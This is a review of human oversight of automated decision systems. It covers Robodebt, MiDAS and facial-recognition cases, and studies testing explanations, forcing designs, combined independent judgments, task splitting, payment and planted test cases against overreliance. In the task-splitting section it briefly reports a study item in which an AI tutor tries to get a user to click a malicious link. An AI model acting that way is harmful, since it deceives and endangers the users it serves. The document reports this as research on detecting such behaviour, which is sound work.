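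Individual challenges also revealed what the institutions had missed or ignored. Tribunal members looking at single cases recognised that averaging could not prove a debt, and two lawsuits in 2019 forced the government to change its position. Such challenges have the weakness Green describes, that the person has to act after the harm has begun. An agency can also settle the cases it expects to lose. In the first of the two lawsuits, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, but went on averaging other people's income.

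### Who takes the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Requiring human oversight can put someone in this position by making them formally responsible for outputs they cannot realistically check.

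Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the technology. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had also admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

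The officers were partly to blame because, as Green acknowledges, they could have investigated properly. A system that is wrong 96 percent of the time gives an officer good reason to do so. The idea of a crumple zone is most useful for asking whether people's blame matches their control. The officers controlled one investigation, while the department's leaders decided whether officers used the system, what training they received and what evidence they needed before an arrest.

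In Robodebt, there was often no operator to blame, and recipients paid for the scheme's errors until the courts intervened. It was difficult to prove which official was at fault. The Federal Court explained that claimants alleging misfeasance in public office must show that the official knew the conduct was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and had a similar state of mind about the harm. The judge thought it would have been much easier to hold the government liable for its officials' actions, but the case settled, so no trial tested this.

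An institution is also better placed than a clerk to discover a systematic error. A clerk who sees one plausible accusation at a time, and seldom learns how it turned out, may never notice that most of them are false. If 93 percent of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong, an agency that fully investigated ten of them, chosen at random, would have had a more than 99.9 percent chance of finding at least six false accusations. Such a check requires no special skill in judging algorithms. Australia's department expanded Robodebt in 2016 without properly evaluating the trials it had run the year before.

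The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended considering a body with the power to audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

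In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms now under way protect individual rights better than they address the structural causes of harm like Robodebt's. One of those causes was a savings target that depended on investigating very few cases. An auditor could have exposed the false debts much sooner, but officials would still have had to meet that target.

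## Measures against overreliance and how well they work

Requiring a person to check a system's outputs helps only if that person can tell right outputs from wrong ones. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, describes clinicians as the "final filter" for AI outputs who often have little insight into how a model reached its conclusion. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn against relying too heavily on this kind of oversight and suggest design strategies to strengthen it. Researchers have tested several such strategies, mostly on volunteers doing short tasks.

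Overreliance falls whenever people follow a system less, so a fall does not show that they have become better at judging its output. In the thousand-case example, the more cautious reviewer accepted half as many wrong flags as the other but was hardly better at telling right flags from wrong ones.

Checking an output is worthwhile when c < p × L, where c is the effort of checking, p is the chance that the output is wrong, and L is the person's own loss from following a wrong output. Many measures against overreliance target one of these terms. An explanation may lower c, a warning may raise the person's estimate of p, and payment for accuracy raises L.

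### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84 percent on the reviews and 65 percent on the test questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

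On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time, better than the AI or unaided people (82 percent). Those who also saw the words behind the AI's answer were right 88 percent of the time. On every task, adding an explanation, even one written by a human expert, did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because it made them more likely to agree with the AI, as the fuller display did in the used-car study.

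Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 percent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most of its errors were on reviews that people found easy, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed its obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. Participants in their study had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

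On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn route made no detectable difference. On mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and were right more often overall. They must have become better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, because most of its answers were right, and following it less often regardless of whether it was right would have lowered their accuracy. This inference rests on an accuracy comparison that the researchers had not planned in advance.

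The same route written out in words ("left, up, right") did not help. When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In a further experiment with 76 people, participants also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read or came with harder mazes.

A route drawn through the maze is close to a proof, since anyone can trace it and see whether it works. A heatmap on an X-ray shows only which areas of the image influenced the model's output, and it did not reliably protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study from overreliance. The maze result therefore supports showing the passage that an answer relies on, or a calculation that the reader can repeat, more than it supports explanations in general. Romeo and Conti warn that both very technical and very simple explanations can reinforce misplaced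 trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

### Judging before seeing the output

Another approach is to make people think before they can follow the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 percent of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, people had to decide first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the other two, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

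| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not make people significantly more accurate overall. The AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals, and judging by the table, people's accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72 to 67 percent. Applying the signal-detection formulas to these averages suggests that discrimination rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and readiness to follow fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. People seem to have become somewhat better at spotting wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice, which was three times as common. With a less accurate AI, the same changes would have raised overall accuracy.

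The study provides little evidence for judging first in particular, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them. People also tended to do worst on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted most, so an organisation that chooses software by its users' ratings may increase overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking chose the best complete replacement 2 percent of the time without the forcing designs and 11 percent of the time with them. Among other people, the rate rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

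The later heart-sound trial had people judge before seeing the AI's output, with no other measure, and found no overall benefit. A first judgment protects people only if they are confident enough in it to keep it when the AI disagrees.

### Combining independent judgments

People can also hold on to their own answers too firmly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ten datasets in which people and an AI judged the same cases, such as possible skin cancers, faked videos and defendants who might be rearrested. When the two disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time if the AI was wrong.

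Berger and colleagues therefore propose the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's answer before judging. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless but the AI classifies it as cancerous. A second dermatologist then examines the image, and the patient has a biopsy only if this doctor also suspects cancer.

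Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. If their errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With h at 80 percent and a at 85 percent, the first person and the AI are both right on 68 of 100 cases and both wrong on 3. They disagree on the remaining 29, and the second person gets about 23 of those right. The total is about 91, compared with 80 for one person and 85 for the AI.

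In practice, errors overlap, because a case that misleads one person often misleads another. In the ten datasets, the second person was right in 71 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong. The procedure still scored higher than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though chance could explain the smallest gains. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95 percent interval 3.73 to 5.27).

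Most of this gain came from a greater readiness to side with the AI, and little from better discrimination between its right and wrong answers. In disagreements, people with advice adopted 34 percent of the AI's right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. The second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong. Discrimination was therefore 0.43 with advice and 0.48 with a second person, while readiness to side with the AI rose from −0.63 to 0.31. This helped because the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. On these averages, always siding with the AI would have settled about as many cases correctly as asking a second person. The second person adds more when people and the AI are about equally accurate.

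These results come from pairing answers people had already given, so nobody worked under the procedure. It also needed a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases, while people with AI advice got no second human opinion, so some of the gain may come from the extra person.

The procedure did worse than AI advice when the second person came from the least accurate third, but 5.6 to 17 points better, depending on the first person's skill, when the second came from the most accurate third. A hospital could therefore save its best readers for disagreements. The procedure did poorly on faked hotel reviews, which unaided people recognised only 51 percent of the time, because a second person who is nearly guessing cannot reliably settle a disagreement. It also cannot catch an error that the first person and the AI share.

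### Giving people part of the task

People who work on only part of a problem can't copy a final answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine smaller ones. The model answered those it was confident about, people answered the remaining fifth or so, and the model then put together a final answer.

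The 59 participants worked on questions for which the model's confidence was low, and 122 of these questions made up the final test. Other groups answered the same questions either alone or while seeing the model's two most likely answers.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown two likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
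| Split tasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two likely answers helped people significantly only when the model was right. Splitting the tasks into smaller questions avoided that pattern, but the answers were no more accurate than those of people working alone, and the model scored 37.7 percent by itself. It is also unclear how independently of the model the participants worked. Xu and colleagues write in their analysis that people did not see the model's answers, but they also describe a screen that displayed a proposed answer beside each smaller question.

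The average combines very different results across tasks. With majority voting, splitting raised accuracy from 45 to 55 percent on 20 questions that required looking up several facts, and from 37.5 to 62.5 percent on 16 questions about long texts. It produced no right answers on 17 questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one of these, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about the tutor's behaviour.

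Without those 17 questions, individual accuracy would be 30.6 percent for split tasks and 24.8 percent for people alone. Removing a method's failures afterwards can easily make it look better, but these failures have an obvious common cause. The model produced the smaller questions, and the people answering them had little chance to add the one that mattered if it was missing.

### Warnings, training and payment

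A general warning, like ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, may make people follow outputs less often but does not help them decide which ones to reject. A warning about a particular case, for example that confidence is low or the type of camera is unfamiliar, can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones if it appears more often when the output is wrong.

The evidence on training is limited because Qazi and colleagues' trial of trained physicians had no untrained group for comparison. Letting people experience a failure may work better than telling them about one. In the life-support experiment, students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to accept its final wrong diagnosis. It is unclear whether they had become better judges or just more suspicious.

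Payment has produced mixed results. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 114 people solve large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, payment and feedback together improved discrimination much more than the forcing designs did in the meal study. But payment helped only a little with the questions about film details. Bansal and colleagues offered an extra bonus on the reviews for scoring above 90 percent, which participants could not do by copying an AI that was right 84 percent of the time. Explanations still did not help them.

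These results fit the idea that payment works when more effort can reveal the right answer. A person can retrace a maze or rework a puzzle, but thinking longer about a film question does not bring back a forgotten detail. An employer who wants to pay for accuracy also has to know which decisions were right, and this usually requires investigating some of them independently.

### Planted test cases

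An institution can test its reviewers by mixing outputs it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. In airport security, software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The institution must remove each planted case before it can affect anyone.

A catch rate based on a few cases is very uncertain. If a reviewer catches a share p of n planted errors, a standard 95 percent interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

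(p + z²/2n ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for the detection rate is roughly 48 to 85 percent, so the reviewer may miss about half of all errors or only about one in seven. With 140 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to between 63 and 76 percent. Getting within 5 points of the true rate takes about 320 planted errors. If the institution plants one in every 100 outputs, a single reviewer would have to handle 32,000 outputs to reach that number. It is therefore often more practical to measure a whole team.

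A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate, so the test also needs outputs known to be right. Suppose two reviewers each reject 14 of 20 wrong outputs, but the first also rejects 4 of 20 right outputs and the second rejects 12. The first has a discrimination score of about 1.4 and the second about 0.3.

The trials with clinicians show that planting errors can reveal how often people miss them, but the trials were not designed to test whether regular planting makes reviewers more careful. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases, or become more alert than they would be if errors were as rare as usual. And an institution can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. For example, the designers of the warning system at Thule did not anticipate that it would mistake the rising moon for a missile attack, so they would not have planted that error.

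### Monitoring, appeals and deciding not to use a system

Monitoring many decisions can reveal patterns that no single reviewer would see. For example, a hospital that pooled its doctors' disagreements with a tool could notice a sudden rise in them, even if each doctor had attributed their own to a few difficult patients. The hospital would then have to investigate a random sample of cases in full to find out whether the tool or the doctors had changed. If a system is wrong in 3 percent of cases, a random sample of 99 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error.

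The sample should include cases that the system did not flag, because reviewers who see only flags never see the misses. In the thousand-case example, 20 of the 830 unflagged cases were true cases. Reviewers who investigated 100 of the 830 at random would find at least one of those 20 about nine times out of ten. Monitoring can't recover outcomes that nobody observed, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released.

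Appeals let the person who knows the facts best supply those the system lacks. But they correct a wrong decision only when the person affected files one and wins. If 10 percent of wronged people appeal and 90 percent of those win, 91 of every 100 wrong decisions still stand. People who never receive notice, like many of those accused through MiDAS, have no real chance to appeal, and a student whom a tool failed to flag would have no decision to appeal against. Appeals do more good when the institution also treats each successful one as evidence about similar cases. Australia's department failed to do this when tribunals rejected income averaging.

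It is best not to let a system's output settle a decision when the outcome depends on a fact that the system lacks and that reviewers have no practical way, or are not allowed the time, to obtain. For example, no explanation or warning could have supplied the fortnightly earnings missing from Robodebt's annual totals. Giving up a system also has drawbacks, since unaided people make mistakes too, and in the Nairobi clinics most of the AI's serious alerts were sound.

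| Measure | Mechanism | Best evidence | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Make checking easier | Vasconcelos and colleagues: less overreliance and higher accuracy on large mazes | Reading time | Bansal and colleagues: no gain over showing confidence, and often more agreement with wrong answers |
| Judging first and other forcing designs | Make people think before following | Buçinca and colleagues: overreliance fell from 64% to 48% | Time and lower user ratings | No gain in overall accuracy, and no benefit from judging first in the heart-sound trial |
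| Independent judgments combined by rule | Keeps the AI from influencing people | Berger and colleagues: 4.45 points above AI advice, in a reanalysis | A second person in 20% to 49% of cases | Errors that the first person and the AI share, and weak second judges |
| Splitting tasks | People answer only the parts the model is unsure about | Xu and colleagues: gains on small sets of fact-finding and reading questions | Redesigning the task | No right answers on 17 questions about suspicious behaviour |
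| Warnings | Raise the expected chance of error | Steyvers and colleagues: wording that matched the model's confidence helped readers | Attention | A general warning does not show which outputs are wrong |
| Training | Gives people experience of failures | Life-support experiment: 2 of 44 accepted a wrong diagnosis after seeing a failure, compared with 9 of 44 who had not seen one | Staff time | Wrong suggestions still misled trained physicians |
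| Payment and feedback | Make checking more worthwhile | Shaw and Nave: discrimination rose from 0.31 to 1.22 | Money, and finding out the right answers | Payment had little effect on questions about film details |
| Planted test cases | Measure how many errors reviewers catch | Clinical trials that revealed missed errors | Reviewers' time and safe removal of the cases | Small samples, and errors nobody thought to plant |
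| Monitoring | Finds patterns across many decisions | Michigan's review: 93% of the fraud findings it checked were wrong | Full investigation of a sample | Outcomes that nobody observed |
| Appeals | Bring in missing facts | Tribunals that set aside Robodebt debts | Effort by the people affected | People who never appeal, and cases the system failed to flag |
| Not letting the output decide | Avoids decisions based on missing facts | Australia's older procedure, in which officers obtained pay records | Staff time and the loss of useful outputs | Mistakes by unaided people |
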